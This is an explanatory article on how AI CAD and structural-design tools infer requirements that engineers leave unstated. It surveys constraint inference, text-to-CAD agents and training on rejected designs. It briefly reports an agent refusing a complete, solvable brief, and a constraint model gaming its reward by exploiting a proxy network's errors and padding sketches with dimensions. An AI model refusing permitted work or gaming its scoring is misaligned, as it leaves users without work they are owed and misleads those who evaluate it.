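# How AI design tools infer what engineers leave unstated

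## What engineers leave unstated in a design

AI design tools turn a plain-language description of a part, called a brief, into a three-dimensional model or a structural problem that a computer can solve. The brief rarely covers everything the part must do. For example, an engineer might write only "design a wall bracket for a 5 kg camera."

The mass gives a downward load of about 49 newtons, but the distance from the wall to the camera is missing. At 150 mm, the weight produces a moment of about 7.4 newton-metres that pulls the top of the bracket away from the wall. At 300 mm, the moment and the pull on the upper bolts both double. Loads in other directions are also missing. Wind pushes an outdoor camera sideways, and an installer on a ladder may grab the bracket for balance. If machinery shakes the wall, months of repeated small stresses can crack the metal, even though each stress would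 be harmless on its own.

Temperature matters if the bracket is plastic and hangs in summer sun. The bolts need room around them for a spanner. The brief names no manufacturing process, though a shop that folds sheet steel cannot make all the shapes a 3D printer can. It gives no tolerances (the permitted variation of a dimension or shape from its nominal value), so nobody knows how closely the holes must match those in the camera. It also gives no factor of safety, the number by which an engineer multiplies the expected loads or stresses before comparing them with the part's strength. That number depends on the consequences of failure, which are less serious if the camera falls into a flower bed than onto a pavement. Each of these is an unstated requirement, a condition the design must meet that appears nowhere in what the tool receives.

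### Why engineers leave things out

Human readers fill most of these gaps without noticing, relying partly on standards, company habits and shared training. An engineer who writes "M6" on a drawing need not add that the thread advances 1 mm per turn, because the metric standard assigns that pitch to any M6 screw with no other pitch marked. A workshop that has always cut its brackets from the same 3 mm sheet has little reason to write the thickness down. Engineers with similar training also share rules of thumb, such as rounding an inside corner so that stress does not concentrate there, and they expect colleagues to follow them without being told.

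Designers know some things that they never put into words. Yang and Wang (2026) note in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* that research on requirements interviews links this tacit knowledge with ambiguity in what clients ask for. In their own study, they tested language agents (language models that work through a task by calling software tools) on fifty structural briefs. Effort is another reason details go unstated. In *Clarify Before You Draw*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that users find it hard to specify every dimension of a complex part but often easy to supply a few when asked. That is plausible, but they assume it in their experiments and do not test it on people.

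Even a finished computer model preserves little of the designer's reasoning. CAD software keeps a history of the steps used to build a part, but as Otey, Company and colleagues observe in *Revisiting the Design Intent Concept in the Context of Mechanical CAD Education* (2018), the history doesn't record why the designer extruded a profile when revolving it would have produced the same solid. More is lost when a file moves between programs. The exchange formats in common use at the time dropped the constraints and modelling operations, so the recipient got only the shape. A 2014 addition to the STEP exchange standard allowed files to include them, but Otey and colleagues knew of no commercial CAD program that supported that part of the standard. They also cite earlier work in which 48% of CAD models failed when designers explored changes to them. Engineers commonly blame such failures on poorly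 communicated intent, but the figure does not establish the cause.

### Two senses of design intent

What the designer means the design to do goes by the name of design intent, and engineers use the phrase in two ways.

In the older usage, which comes from parametric CAD, design intent means how a model should behave when someone alters it. *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (2026) describes parametric CAD as representing dimensions and relationships among features explicitly, so that the geometry updates when one of them changes. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers usually start with a flat sketch of points, lines and circles, tied together by constraints such as "parallel", "equal" or a fixed diameter, and then extrude or revolve it into a solid. Suppose the camera bracket has two bolt holes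 and an engineer widens the plate. The holes might stay the same distance apart, or each might keep its distance from the nearer edge. The two versions look identical until the edit, but afterward only the first will still fit the holes already in the wall.

Otey and colleagues illustrate the choice with a cylindrical casing whose hole must share its axis. A designer can constrain two circles to be concentric and extrude them, extrude a cylinder and then cut a coaxial hole, or revolve a thin rectangle around an axis. All three methods produce the same shape, but they put the intent in different places, some easier for the next engineer to find than others. Otey and colleagues consider "anticipated behavior when altered" too narrow a definition of design intent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses a similar definition, the designer's intentions about how a model "may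 be instantiated or modified", but other researchers include function, manufacturability or the underlying purpose of the object.

Yang and Wang use the phrase more narrowly, to mean the problem the engineer wants solved. Their setting is topology optimization, in which a computer works out where to place material in a given space so that a structure performs best under stated loads and limits. The computer needs a specification, a complete and structured statement of the problem. For the camera bracket, it would include the space available, the material and how much of it to use, the faces that bolt to the wall, the size and direction of the force, and any region to keep solid or empty. Under this narrower meaning, software can check whether two specifications state the same problem. However, the specification leaves out the design's purpose, so it records where a load acts but not the reason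 for it.

A design can satisfy one kind of intent and fail the other. A bracket model may keep its holes in place through every edit and still be too weak, because someone sized it for a camera half as heavy. A topology-optimized bracket may solve the right structural problem but leave the program as a mesh of triangles, with no dimensions to change. Text-to-CAD tools generate a CAD model from a description in ordinary language. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as programming, in which the tool writes a short program, often in Python, that builds the solid when run. To satisfy both kinds of intent, the program has to build the part the engineer meant and keep doing so when the engineer changes a number in it.

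### Four responses to a gap

A tool that meets a missing fact can infer it from data, apply a default, ask the designer, or refuse the job.

AI design tools infer missing details by supplying what usually accompanies a part of the same kind, as learned from past designs. Text-to-CAD tools can hardly avoid doing this. *ExpConCAD* (2026) notes that most methods expect a description to spell out every operation, dimension and spatial relation, but real descriptions omit some of the relations a program needs. *ReliCAD* (2026) describes a tool that looks for missing critical dimensions, unclear reference objects and contradictions before it builds anything, then completes or revises the uncertain items. The usual answer may be wrong for a particular part. For example, past designs for indoor brackets contain no information about the wind on an outdoor one. A guessed dimension also looks the same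 as a stated one in the finished model. The data may be poor too. Most of the sketches in the collection that Casey and colleagues used had too few constraints or too many.

One of the fifty briefs that Yang and Wang wrote is similar to the camera bracket. It describes an aluminium mount, bolted to a gantry at one end and carrying 80 newtons at the other, that should be "as light as practical", but it doesn't specify how much material that allows. The intended answer was 15% of the available volume. In three of their test set-ups the agent guessed, and the mount had 33–38% more material than intended. No strength check would have flagged the excess.

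A default is a value or rule fixed in advance for every job. Many are harmless. If a brief names an aluminium alloy but gives no stiffness, a handbook figure will do, so Yang and Wang accept stiffness values within 3% of their own. Another default in their system is more troublesome. Before releasing a final design, the system divides the space into cells two to eight times finer than the engineer specified. The smoothing that limits fine detail works over a set number of cells, so a finer grid shortens its physical reach and changes the problem being solved. The record of the run shows the new grid, but the engineer never approves it. Defaults generally carry this risk because engineers may not know the software has made a choice they should review.

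A tool can avoid guessing by asking the designer for clarification before it commits to an interpretation, but this takes the designer's time. Yuan and colleagues built a clarifying agent for text-to-CAD because existing models tended to invent dimensions when the text was ambiguous. Their agent reads the prompt first, then asks all its questions in a single message. Tools can ask too many questions. When Yang and Wang let their main agent ask, 45 of its 59 questions were about briefs they had classed as fully stated. Tools can also ask too few, because an agent has to recognise a gap before it can ask about it. Both teams made sure that correct answers were available, but an engineer who has never measured the vibration of the wall cannot answer a question about it correctly.

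Refusal is the right response when the problem has no answer as stated. One of the fifty briefs describes an arm that hangs on a single hinge pin, turns freely and must carry 400 newtons at its far end. Such an arm would swing down however its material was distributed. But a cautious tool may also refuse work it could do. In one test set-up, the agent refused a brief for a steel riser block, a part that sits on the bed of a press, although the brief included everything the calculation needed. For the camera bracket, a refusal helps only if the tool names the missing fact, which is almost the same as asking for it.

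### Checks that miss what nobody wrote down

Engineers divide the checking of a design into verification and validation. *Data-Driven Methods and AI in Engineering Design* (Afifi, Wittig and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as checking whether the design meets its specification, and validation as checking how it performs in the real world. Simulation specialists make a similar distinction between checking whether the computer solved the model's equations correctly and checking whether the model represents the intended problem for its intended use. For the bracket, engineers might verify that the part holds 49 newtons with the required factor of safety. To validate the design, they would check whether a static load of 49 newtons is the right one for a camera in the wind.

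Verification misses unstated requirements because there is no written condition to check the design against. Validation should reveal them, but it is the stage where automation has done least. Afifi and colleagues analysed 114 publications from 2014 to mid-2024 on machine learning and statistical methods in product development and found few contributions to validation. Their search ended before most current language-model tools appeared, so this may have changed.

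Researchers who build text-to-CAD tools have mostly relied on something weaker than either, a score for how closely the output resembles one reference shape. The most common is the Chamfer distance. A program samples points on both surfaces, measures the distance from each point to the nearest one on the other shape, and averages the results in both directions. Identical shapes score close to zero. Mallis and colleagues object that a prompt seldom determines a single shape, so the score penalises valid designs that differ from the reference. It also rewards some bad designs. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 106 multi-component designs, gives the example of a sound chair that may score badly because its proportions differ from the reference, while a near-copy may score well even though its parts do not join.

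Mallis and colleagues replace the score with small test programs that measure the generated solid, checking for instance that a hole passes all the way through. This is an improvement for stated requirements, but the tests come from the prompt alone, so they miss any requirement the prompt leaves out. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, found the same limit with a checklist. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twelve text-to-CAD tasks, and all twelve results met every listed requirement. Typical errors still included gaps where structures should have joined and drive components with nothing to hold them in place. The checklist didn't include a requirement that the parts be connected, presumably because no engineer would think to list it.

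A result can therefore be geometrically valid, numerically correct and still wrong for its purpose. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's programs ran for 99% of the designs, and about 90% produced valid geometry, meaning closed solids that neither cut through themselves nor overlap. Only 58% passed all the checks, including whether the right components were present and properly joined. A language model assessed function from the drawings, without any physical test.

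Numerical checks don't protect against a faulty brief either. Yang and Wang wrote a valve bracket brief that placed a 600-newton load inside a region that had to stay empty for the valve handle. Their software normally blocks such contradictions. When they turned off the rule that blocks them, the solver finished and its result passed every numerical check, because the method gives empty space a tiny artificial stiffness to keep the equations solvable. The resulting structure was about 380 million times more flexible than the one for the corrected problem.

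Some errors appear only when an engineer edits the part. Zou and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra rebuild existing solids as parametric models, then changed the models' dimensions one at a time. In one housing, the holes weren't linked to the depth of the body, so new material closed them when the researchers made the housing deeper.

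## Inferring the constraints of a CAD sketch

An edit can spoil a part when the CAD model lacks the relations that should have guided the edit. Many of those relations belong in the sketches behind the solid, and designers often skip them because adding them by hand is slow. Casey and colleagues at Autodesk trained a model to add them. They scored its attempts with the constraint solver in Autodesk's Fusion, the component that works out where everything in a sketch must go. They aimed to capture design intent in the older, parametric sense.

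### Degrees of freedom

A sketch is made of points, lines, arcs and circles, which are called primitives. Each primitive has degrees of freedom, the independent numbers that fix its position and size. A line has four (two coordinates for each end), and a circle has three (two for the centre and one for the radius). Constraints remove degrees of freedom.

In a sketch of a rectangular plate with one hole, the plate's four lines have 16 degrees of freedom when drawn separately. Joining them at the corners removes eight, and making two of them horizontal and two vertical removes four more. That leaves the plate's width, height and position on the page. Two dimensions set the width and height, and fixing one corner sets the position. The hole then needs a diameter, a height above the bottom edge, and one relation that sets its horizontal position.

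Without that last relation, the sketch is under-constrained, and nobody can be sure where the hole will end up when the plate changes. With it, the sketch is fully constrained. Adding another relation makes the sketch over-constrained, which may cause no problem at first. In a plate 100 mm wide, a hole can be 50 mm from both the left and right edges. But if someone changes the width to 120 mm, no position satisfies both distances, and the sketch is unsolvable.

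A sketch can also be unstable, meaning the solver satisfies the constraints only by moving the geometry away from where the designer drew it. A stray constraint that puts the hole's centre on a corner of the plate would cause this. Casey and colleagues divided the sketch plane into a grid and counted a sketch as unstable if any primitive moved into a different cell. Their grid had only four cells along each axis, and they acknowledge that some visibly distorted sketches passed as stable. The conditions can overlap, so a fully constrained sketch may still be unstable.

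### Training with solver feedback

The training data came from SketchGraphs, a collection of sketches that people made in Onshape, another CAD program. Casey and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only sketches with at most 16 primitives and 64 constraints, which left 2.8 million. Only 8.3% of these were fully constrained, and 16% were over-constrained. The median sketch had no dimensions at all.

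The starting point was Vitruvion, an existing model that takes the geometry of a sketch and generates a list of constraints one at a time, much as a language model generates words. Each entry gives a type of constraint and the primitives it applies to. The model doesn't choose any numbers, so if it adds a dimension for the distance from the hole to the left edge, the solver supplies the 50 mm. This base model was trained to imitate the sketches in the collection, so it also reproduced their missing constraints, and it fully constrained only 8.9% of the sketches it was given.

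Casey and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on only the sketches that the solver had found to be fully constrained, stable and free of excess constraints. This raised the share to 34%.

The largest gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A valid set of constraints scored the share of curves that were fully constrained plus the share of points that were, minus 0.25 if the sketch was unstable. If the shares are fractions rather than percentages, as the size of the penalty suggests, a perfect sketch scores 2. An over-constrained or unsolvable sketch scored −1, and any other failure −0.5. The solver also tried the constraints one at a time and dropped those that caused problems. Training penalised each dropped constraint individually, so the model got feedback on specific constraints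 as well as on the whole set.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) did best of the training methods compared. The model produced eight sets of constraints for each sketch, and RLOO compared each set's score with the average of the other seven. It then made the model more likely to produce the sets that beat that average. A simpler method, Expert Iteration, also generated eight sets per sketch but discarded those that failed the solver's checks and trained the model on the rest.

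The results of Casey and colleagues, in percent:

| Model | Fully constrained | Over-constrained | Stable | All conditions met, one attempt | All conditions met, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.9 | 16.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 34.2 | 15.3 | 92.5 | 33.3 | 42.6 |
| Expert Iteration | 71.7 | 7.3 | 85.5 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| RLOO | 93.1 | 2.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 85.0 |

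Autodesk quotes the 93% figure, but 83.6% is closer to what a designer would care about, because it is the share of first attempts that are fully constrained, solvable, stable and not over-constrained. RLOO also reduced stability by about three percentage points compared with the fine-tuned model. That is a small loss, and the comparison probably makes the earlier models look better than they are, since a sketch with few constraints has little to distort it.

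Extra attempts barely helped RLOO because its outputs had become repetitive. Only 32% of its constraint sets were unique among the eight it generated for the same sketch, compared with 65% for the base model, so a designer who wants alternatives would have fewer to choose from.

Using the real solver was important. Casey and colleagues first trained a second network to predict the solver's results, which would have given faster feedback. But the constraint model learned to exploit that network's errors, so its predicted score kept rising while the true share of fully constrained curves fell. The real solver is slower. One pass through the data took about three days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, with roughly half the time spent on the solver and related conversion work.

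### Several correct answers for one hole

None of this establishes that the constraints are the ones the designer wanted. Suppose the hole is halfway along the 100 mm plate. The designer may want it to stay 50 mm from the left edge, to match a bolt already in the wall, or to stay in the centre, so that the plate hangs evenly. Either relation removes the last degree of freedom. But when the plate grows to 120 mm, the hole is 50 mm from the left edge in one version and 60 mm in the other. (If the designer had measured from the right edge, it would be at 70 mm.)

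The solver's feedback cannot distinguish these versions. Each earns the maximum score because every curve and point is fully constrained and nothing moves. The score depends on the sketch at its drawn size, where the versions are identical, and the training did not include an edit that would show how they differ.

The model can still favour one version because designers did so in similar sketches, and this inference from past designs may often work. However, the solver's score gives the model no reason to keep those habits, and it appears to have abandoned some of them. Willis, Casey and Zhang (2025) report in *AI Alignment in CAD Design* that the model learned to collect reward by adding far too many dimensions. On a plate with four matching bolt holes, four separate diameters constrain the holes just as fully as one diameter and three "equal" relations. But with separate diameters, a designer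 who enlarges one hole has to remember to change the other three. The team added a penalty for dimensions. The reward terms that Casey and colleagues published don't include that penalty, so the 93% result presumably comes from the version without it.

Willis, Casey and Zhang also asked five professional designers to compare constraint sets from five versions of the model, two at a time, on 30 sketches, for 1,500 comparisons in all. The designers preferred Expert Iteration to the fine-tuned model 83% of the time, the best result of any version, even though Expert Iteration fully constrained only 72% of sketches, about 20 percentage points fewer than RLOO. I would not put much weight on the exact ranking with only five judges, but the results suggest that a higher solver score doesn't necessarily mean a better set of constraints. The designers also had to pick one set from each pair, so the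 set they preferred could still be wrong.

Casey and colleagues call full constraint a "necessary first step" toward capturing design intent, and they leave explicit intent and human preferences to future work. This is reasonable, because a hole with no fixed position cannot be relied on to end up where the engineer intends. But in their conclusion they go further and present the method as a way to preserve design intent.

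The training data also excludes symmetry constraints, along with a few other less common types, to simplify the learning task. This is awkward because the paper illustrates design intent with a sketch that stays symmetrical after an edit. The model can sometimes get the same effect with other constraints, such as one that fixes a hole's centre to the midpoint of a line. But the sketch must already contain a suitable line, because the model adds only constraints, not geometry.

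### AutoConstrain in use

Autodesk sells a tool of this kind as AutoConstrain, a feature of Fusion that it began releasing in January 2025. Willis, Katz and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *Using AI to Power AutoConstrain in Fusion Automated Sketching*. They took sketches that people had constrained, removed some of the constraints at random and trained the model to restore them, so the tool can complete a half-finished sketch while keeping the constraints the designer has already set. They then fine-tuned the model on fully constrained sketches and steered its output towards fully constrained results. Their description includes no reinforcement learning from the solver, so the 93% figure doesn't apply to the product as first released.

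The designer has more control in AutoConstrain than in the research experiments. The tool offers several sets of constraints, and the designer picks one or requests more (Brown, 2025, *AutoConstrain for Fusion is here!*). If the designer deletes an unwanted constraint and refreshes the result, the tool offers a replacement. The designer can also set a datum, the point from which the tool starts its dimensions. For the plate, a datum on the left edge would favour the version in which the hole stays 50 mm from that edge, but the designer has to know that the choice matters.

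The latest usage figures come from Autodesk's *Q426 Opening Commentary*, which its chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, delivered in February 2026. AutoConstrain had supplied more than 3.8 million constraints since its launch, up from 2.6 million a quarter earlier. Commercial users accepted almost two thirds of its suggestions, and 90% of the resulting sketches were fully constrained. Anagnost credited the higher acceptance rate to retraining and a better interface, but he did not describe the retraining.

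Acceptance is better evidence of intent than a solver score, because the user usually knows what the part is for, but it is still weak evidence. A designer may accept a set of constraints that looks tidy and discover the problem months later, when someone widens the plate. Autodesk has published no figures on how often users correct constraints they had accepted. The numbers also fall short of the company's advertising. Before the release, Autodesk promised the "perfect set of relationships to maintain design intent" and sketches that were "always fully constrained".

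In Autodesk's *Q127 Opening Commentary*, from May 2026, Anagnost summarized the company's approach as "AI can generate, and our engines can validate", and named AutoConstrain as an example of its progress. For a sketch, the engine can confirm that the constraints are consistent and complete. This check is closer to verification than to validation, because the engine has no record of what the designer wanted a hole to do.

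### Setting relations while building the part

AutoConstrain works on existing geometry. Alternatively, a model can state the relations as it creates the shape. *A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIDL, a programming language for this purpose. A language model writes a program that names the pieces of a design and the relations between them, such as "horizontal" or "coincident", and a solver calculates the coordinates. This suits language models, which handle named relations better than long geometric calculations.

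Jones and colleagues compared flat drawings made in AIDL with ones made in OpenSCAD, a widely used CAD language that has no constraints between parts. The AIDL drawings looked about as good and were much easier to edit, even though the language model had never seen AIDL in training. An AIDL program for the plate would contain a line specifying whether the hole is centred or a fixed distance from the edge, so an engineer could check the choice before making an edit. The choice could still be wrong, and Jones and colleagues note that it is hard to add enough constraints without adding too many.

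*A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (Cheng, Zhai et al., September 2026) extended the idea to solid parts. An agent harness is the software around an AI model that gives it tools and checks its work. The paper's harness, DIP-CAD, starts from a single picture of a finished part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then rebuilds the part step by step in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, and compares a preview of each step with the picture before accepting the step.

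DIP-CAD gives every existing edge and face a label, so the model can attach a new feature to a particular edge rather than a position in space. If the edge moves, the feature moves with it. The harness adds the sketch constraints by fixed rules. It looks for lines that nearly coincide, radii that nearly match and points that are nearly symmetrical, and turns each near-match into a constraint. It adds links to the rest of the part first, then relations within the sketch, then dimensions for any remaining degrees of freedom. FreeCAD's solver rejects any constraint that would over-constrain the sketch.

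These rules include symmetry, and they use all the available relations before adding dimensions, which avoids the large number of dimensions that Autodesk's model produced. But they are defaults that treat an apparent relation in the drawing as one the designer intended. A hole that happens to sit at the middle of a plate would probably be constrained to the centre, whatever the reason for its position.

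Cheng and colleagues tested editing directly by multiplying the depth of every extrusion by 1.1, in both the generated model and the original, and comparing the results. Their main measure was intersection over union, the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, which is 1 for identical shapes. On 100 varied parts, DIP-CAD scored 11.1% higher than the best competing method before the edit and 7.0% higher after it. On 100 simpler parts from DeepCAD, an older collection, the gains were 5.6% and 4.2%. All of DIP-CAD's models rebuilt without errors after the edit.

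The absolute scores are less impressive. DIP-CAD averaged 0.47 on the varied parts before any edit, so the typical reconstruction was far from an exact copy. The competing method, CAD-Coder, averaged 0.43, but only over the 18 of 100 parts it built.

Switching off the links between new sketches and existing geometry barely changed the score before editing, which fell from 0.473 to 0.470, but only 89% of the models rebuilt successfully after the edit. A test of the static shape would have missed nearly all of that damage, which is a good argument for including edits in any benchmark of parametric CAD.

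The edit was mild. Changing the depth of an extruded plate alters its thickness but not its outline, so a centred hole and a hole 50 mm from the edge would get the same score. Cheng and colleagues accept that their scores cannot fully show whether a model preserves intent, partly because designers can legitimately build the same shape in many ways. They therefore examined one generated part in detail, changing its sketch dimensions, depths, fillet radii and angles in turn. When they enlarged its central hole, the circles linked to that hole grew with it and the later features stayed attached. The links worked as built, but the agent had only a picture of the finished part, which doesn't show which dimensions its designer expected to change together.

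## Filling in missing relations from past designs

AutoConstrain starts with a sketch and DIP-CAD with a picture, but a text-to-CAD tool may have only a sentence. The prompt "a flat plate with two circular through holes" gives no sizes or positions and does not rule out overlapping holes. A machinist would keep the holes apart without being told. *ExpConCAD* describes a tool that tries to supply this kind of knowledge, partly from a record of earlier failures.

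### From a sentence to a plate

The tool uses a general language model and works in three steps. First, the model decides how to build the part before it chooses any numbers. It writes its programs in CadQuery, a Python library in which a hole is made by subtracting one solid from another. The plate therefore needs a flat box, two cylinders to cut the holes, and two subtractions. This list shows that relations are missing between each cylinder and the plate, and between the two cylinders.

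In the second step, the model fills in the missing relations. The centre of each hole must lie inside the plate's outline. The distance between the centres must exceed the sum of the radii, or the holes will overlap. Each cutter must be longer than the plate is thick, so that the hole goes all the way through. The model then picks dimensions that satisfy these relations. For example, a plate 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 10 mm thick could have two holes of 8 mm radius with centres 50 mm apart.

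CadQuery centres its boxes and cylinders on the origin, so a 12 mm cutter extends 1 mm beyond each face of the 10 mm plate. With the cutter shifted up by 3 mm, it stops 2 mm short of the bottom and leaves a blind hole. To cut all the way through, the cutter's length should be at least the plate's thickness plus twice the shift, which is 16 mm here.

In the third step, the model writes the program and runs it. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and can revise the code up to three times. It has to keep the construction and the relations unchanged, so that fixing a typing error doesn't move a hole.

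These conditions rule out absurd plates but still allow bad ones. A hole with an 8 mm radius can be centred 3 mm inside the outline, so that it breaks through the edge. Two such holes with centres 16.1 mm apart leave 0.1 mm of metal between them. An engineer would want far more metal than that, and holes that match the bolts on the part the plate attaches to. A tool can't infer the bolt spacing from past plates, because it depends on that other part.

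### A memory built from failures

To build the memory, the researchers sampled 1,500 descriptions from a training set and ran the tool on them without any memory. GPT-5 used pictures of each result to score how well it matched the description, from 0 to 10, and to diagnose the errors. Any result below 7 counted as a failure.

The model then turned each failure into a lesson with three parts: the situation where it applies, the relation that should hold, and a hint for writing the code. It tried the same description again with the lesson in its prompt. If the score rose by more than two points, the lesson went into the memory. Otherwise the model revised the lesson and tried again, up to three times. The largest memory for GPT-5 held 500 lessons from 158 failed cases.

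An AI design tool can store lessons from past designs, such as a lesson about keeping cutters apart from a plate with overlapping holes. The tool searches these lessons by situation, such as two cutters in one body, so a lesson from a cylinder with side holes can help with a plate. It adds the three closest lessons to the prompt.

A lesson helps only if its label matches its content. One failed case was a tall cylinder with a smaller solid cylinder inside its central hole. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, wrote a single lesson that was supposed to cover both the hole and the inner cylinder but gave a rule only for the inner cylinder. GPT-5 wrote a separate lesson for each. This may be why Qwen's results stopped improving after 50 lessons while GPT-5 benefited from a larger memory.

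Another case involved a rectangular block with two rectangular openings. Without the memory, Qwen sealed both openings inside the block. With the memory, it retrieved a lesson from a hollow beam, that the inner solid must be at least as long as the outer one, and correctly cut the openings all the way through. The same lesson would ruin a hollow float, because it would let water in.

### How much the memory helped

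The main test used 200 descriptions chosen for their difficulty. The strongest competing method was CADCodeVerify, in which a model inspects pictures of its result and revises the code. All results below are for GPT-5. In the first column of scores, each invalid output receives a score close to the worst valid score.

| Method | Score out of 10, all outputs | Score out of 10, valid outputs only | Invalid outputs |
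|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 4.09 | 5.89 | 38.5% |
| CADCodeVerify | 5.16 | 6.00 | 21.0% |
| ExpConCAD without memory | 6.14 | 6.16 | 0.5% |
| ExpConCAD with memory | 6.60 | 6.62 | 0.5% |

The full tool beats plain prompting by 2.5 points when invalid outputs count, but by only 0.7 points when they don't. Most of the gain therefore comes from producing more programs that run, which has little to do with filling in missing relations. A prompt tailored to CadQuery cut invalid outputs from 38.5% to 8.0% on its own, and running and repairing the code cut them to 1.5%.

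Neither column is a perfectly fair comparison. Plain prompting probably produced valid models for the easier descriptions, which would inflate its score in the second column. But the researchers picked the 200 descriptions from those on which plain prompting and a similar method scored worst, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary descriptions. On the full benchmark of 952 descriptions, the memory slightly lowered GPT-5's score, from 7.72 to 7.69.

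The clearest evidence for the approach comes from tests with steps removed. GPT-5 scored 5.61 on valid outputs with code repair but neither reasoning step, and did no better (5.56) when asked to complete the relations directly from the sentence. Its score rose to 6.16 when it first worked out the construction and then completed the relations. It seems that a model must identify where relations are missing before it can supply them.

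All these scores come from GPT-5, a vision-language model, which looked at two pictures of each part. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those of five experienced CAD users on 50 parts (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But GPT-5 also wrote the designs and decided which lessons to keep, so the memory may partly reflect what GPT-5 tends to rate highly. Overlap with the reference shape doesn't depend on GPT-5's judgment, and for valid outputs it was almost the same with plain prompting (0.372) as with the full tool (0.373). Overlap is a crude measure when descriptions are vague, so this result doesn't refute or support the higher scores.

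The *ReliCAD* tool records the dimensions it fills in in a written specification, then checks the finished model against that specification. In the paper's own tests, 99.8% of the models were valid. However, the automatic check can't catch a bad guess. If the tool wrongly guessed that a plate is 5 mm thick, a 5 mm plate passes. An engineer can spot the error by reading the specification.

### Learning from rejected designs

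ExpConCAD stores its failures as text, but a generative model can also learn from failures during training. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, using invalid designs that it calls negative data. It attributes much of the rule-breaking in generated designs to training sets that contain only valid examples. A model that has seen only valid bicycle frames, for example, has to guess what makes a frame invalid.

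The method modifies a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two models against each other. A generator turns random numbers into designs, and a discriminator classifies designs as real or generated. The generator learns to produce designs that the discriminator classifies as real. In the modified version, the discriminator sorts designs into three classes (valid, invalid and generated), and the generator learns to produce designs that the discriminator classifies as valid.

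For any design *x*, the discriminator estimates the probability of each class. If the training set has equal numbers of valid and invalid examples, dividing the "valid" probability by the "invalid" one estimates how many times as common designs like *x* are among the valid examples as among the invalid ones. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a ratio of three. An earlier method put invalid and generated designs into one class, so it did not estimate this ratio directly. Regenwetter and colleagues also added a reward for variety, because a generator that avoids the boundary between valid and invalid designs tends to produce only a few safe ones.

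They first tested the idea on two artificial problems where each "design" is a point on a plane. In one, the valid points form clusters with a forbidden zone in the middle of each. In the other, the valid points are spread evenly over an area dotted with forbidden circles. They switched off the reward for variety in these data-size tests. On the clusters, a GAN trained on 16,000 valid points put 11.9% of its output in the forbidden zones. With 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points, an eighth as much data, only 2.0% of the output was invalid. On the dotted area, 3.3% of the output was invalid with 16,000 valid points, and 0.7% with 4,000 valid and 4,000 invalid points.

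The gains were smaller and less consistent on twelve engineering tasks, which ranged from springs and welded beams to car bodies. The new method produced significantly fewer invalid designs than an ordinary GAN on eight of them. The invalid share fell from 1.7% to 0.5% for welded beams but did not improve for bicycle frames. The earlier method had the lowest invalid rate on eight of the twelve tasks, but its designs were generally less varied.

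No method worked well on ship hulls. About 94% of the ordinary GAN's hulls were invalid, and adding negative data reduced this only to 92%. At that rate, a designer would have to generate about a dozen hulls, on average, to get a valid one.

The last test used pictures of topology-optimized structures, which are invalid if any material is disconnected from the rest. An ordinary GAN produced invalid structures 32.8% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues lowered the rate to 17.6% by training with negative examples made by adding floating specks to valid structures. Using invalid structures the ordinary GAN had generated as the negative examples lowered it to 14.8%, and only these examples also reduced the average amount of floating material. Regenwetter and colleagues had expected the GAN's output to work better, since near misses show the boundary between valid and invalid structures more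 precisely than obvious fakes do.

A rejected design can reveal a requirement nobody wrote down. If a foundry has sent back every casting with a certain kind of corner, a model could learn to avoid that corner. These experiments don't show a model learning an unwritten rule, though. In the structures test, for instance, a program could check for floating material, so the rule had been written down and was missing only from the model's instructions. Companies may also lack the data if their archives keep only approved parts. Regenwetter and colleagues note that some research teams throw away the invalid designs they find while building a dataset.

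### What followed the negative-data work

Later CAD research has mostly used the easiest source of rejections, the CAD software itself. In *CADCrafter*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn pictures into CAD commands. They used a CAD compiler to sort the model's outputs into those that built a solid and those that failed, then used 10,000 pairs of good and bad outputs to train the model to favour the good ones. This cut the share of invalid outputs from 8.1% to 4.2% when the input was a single picture.

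In *cadrille*, Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning. The model earned up to 10 points for overlap with the target shape and lost 10 if its program produced no valid solid. On images from a dataset of scanned objects, invalid outputs fell from 7.7% to 0.1% and average overlap rose from 56% to 65%, though many of the shapes still differed substantially from their targets.

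*CAD-Judge* (2025) found that accept-or-reject labels from fixed rules led to more accurate shapes than preferences from GPT-4o, a vision-language model. But fixed rules and compilers can reject only the faults they are programmed to detect. For example, a compiler that rejects an outline that doesn't close will still accept the plate with 0.1 mm of metal between its holes.

Other work applies richer engineering rules. *MiDShip* (2026) reports that none of 6,020 random ship structures met all 25 of its constraints. A search that started from near misses produced 496 designs, 65% of which met them all. In *GenISys*, Bagazinski and Ahmed (2026) assembled 217,999 proposals for whole cargo ships, only 16,247 of which passed every check. They kept the failures, with labels, citing the negative-data work as a reason. Their best generator met all the constraints and a cost target in 56% of requests.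 That is encouraging after the 92% failure rate for hulls, although the ships, rules and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

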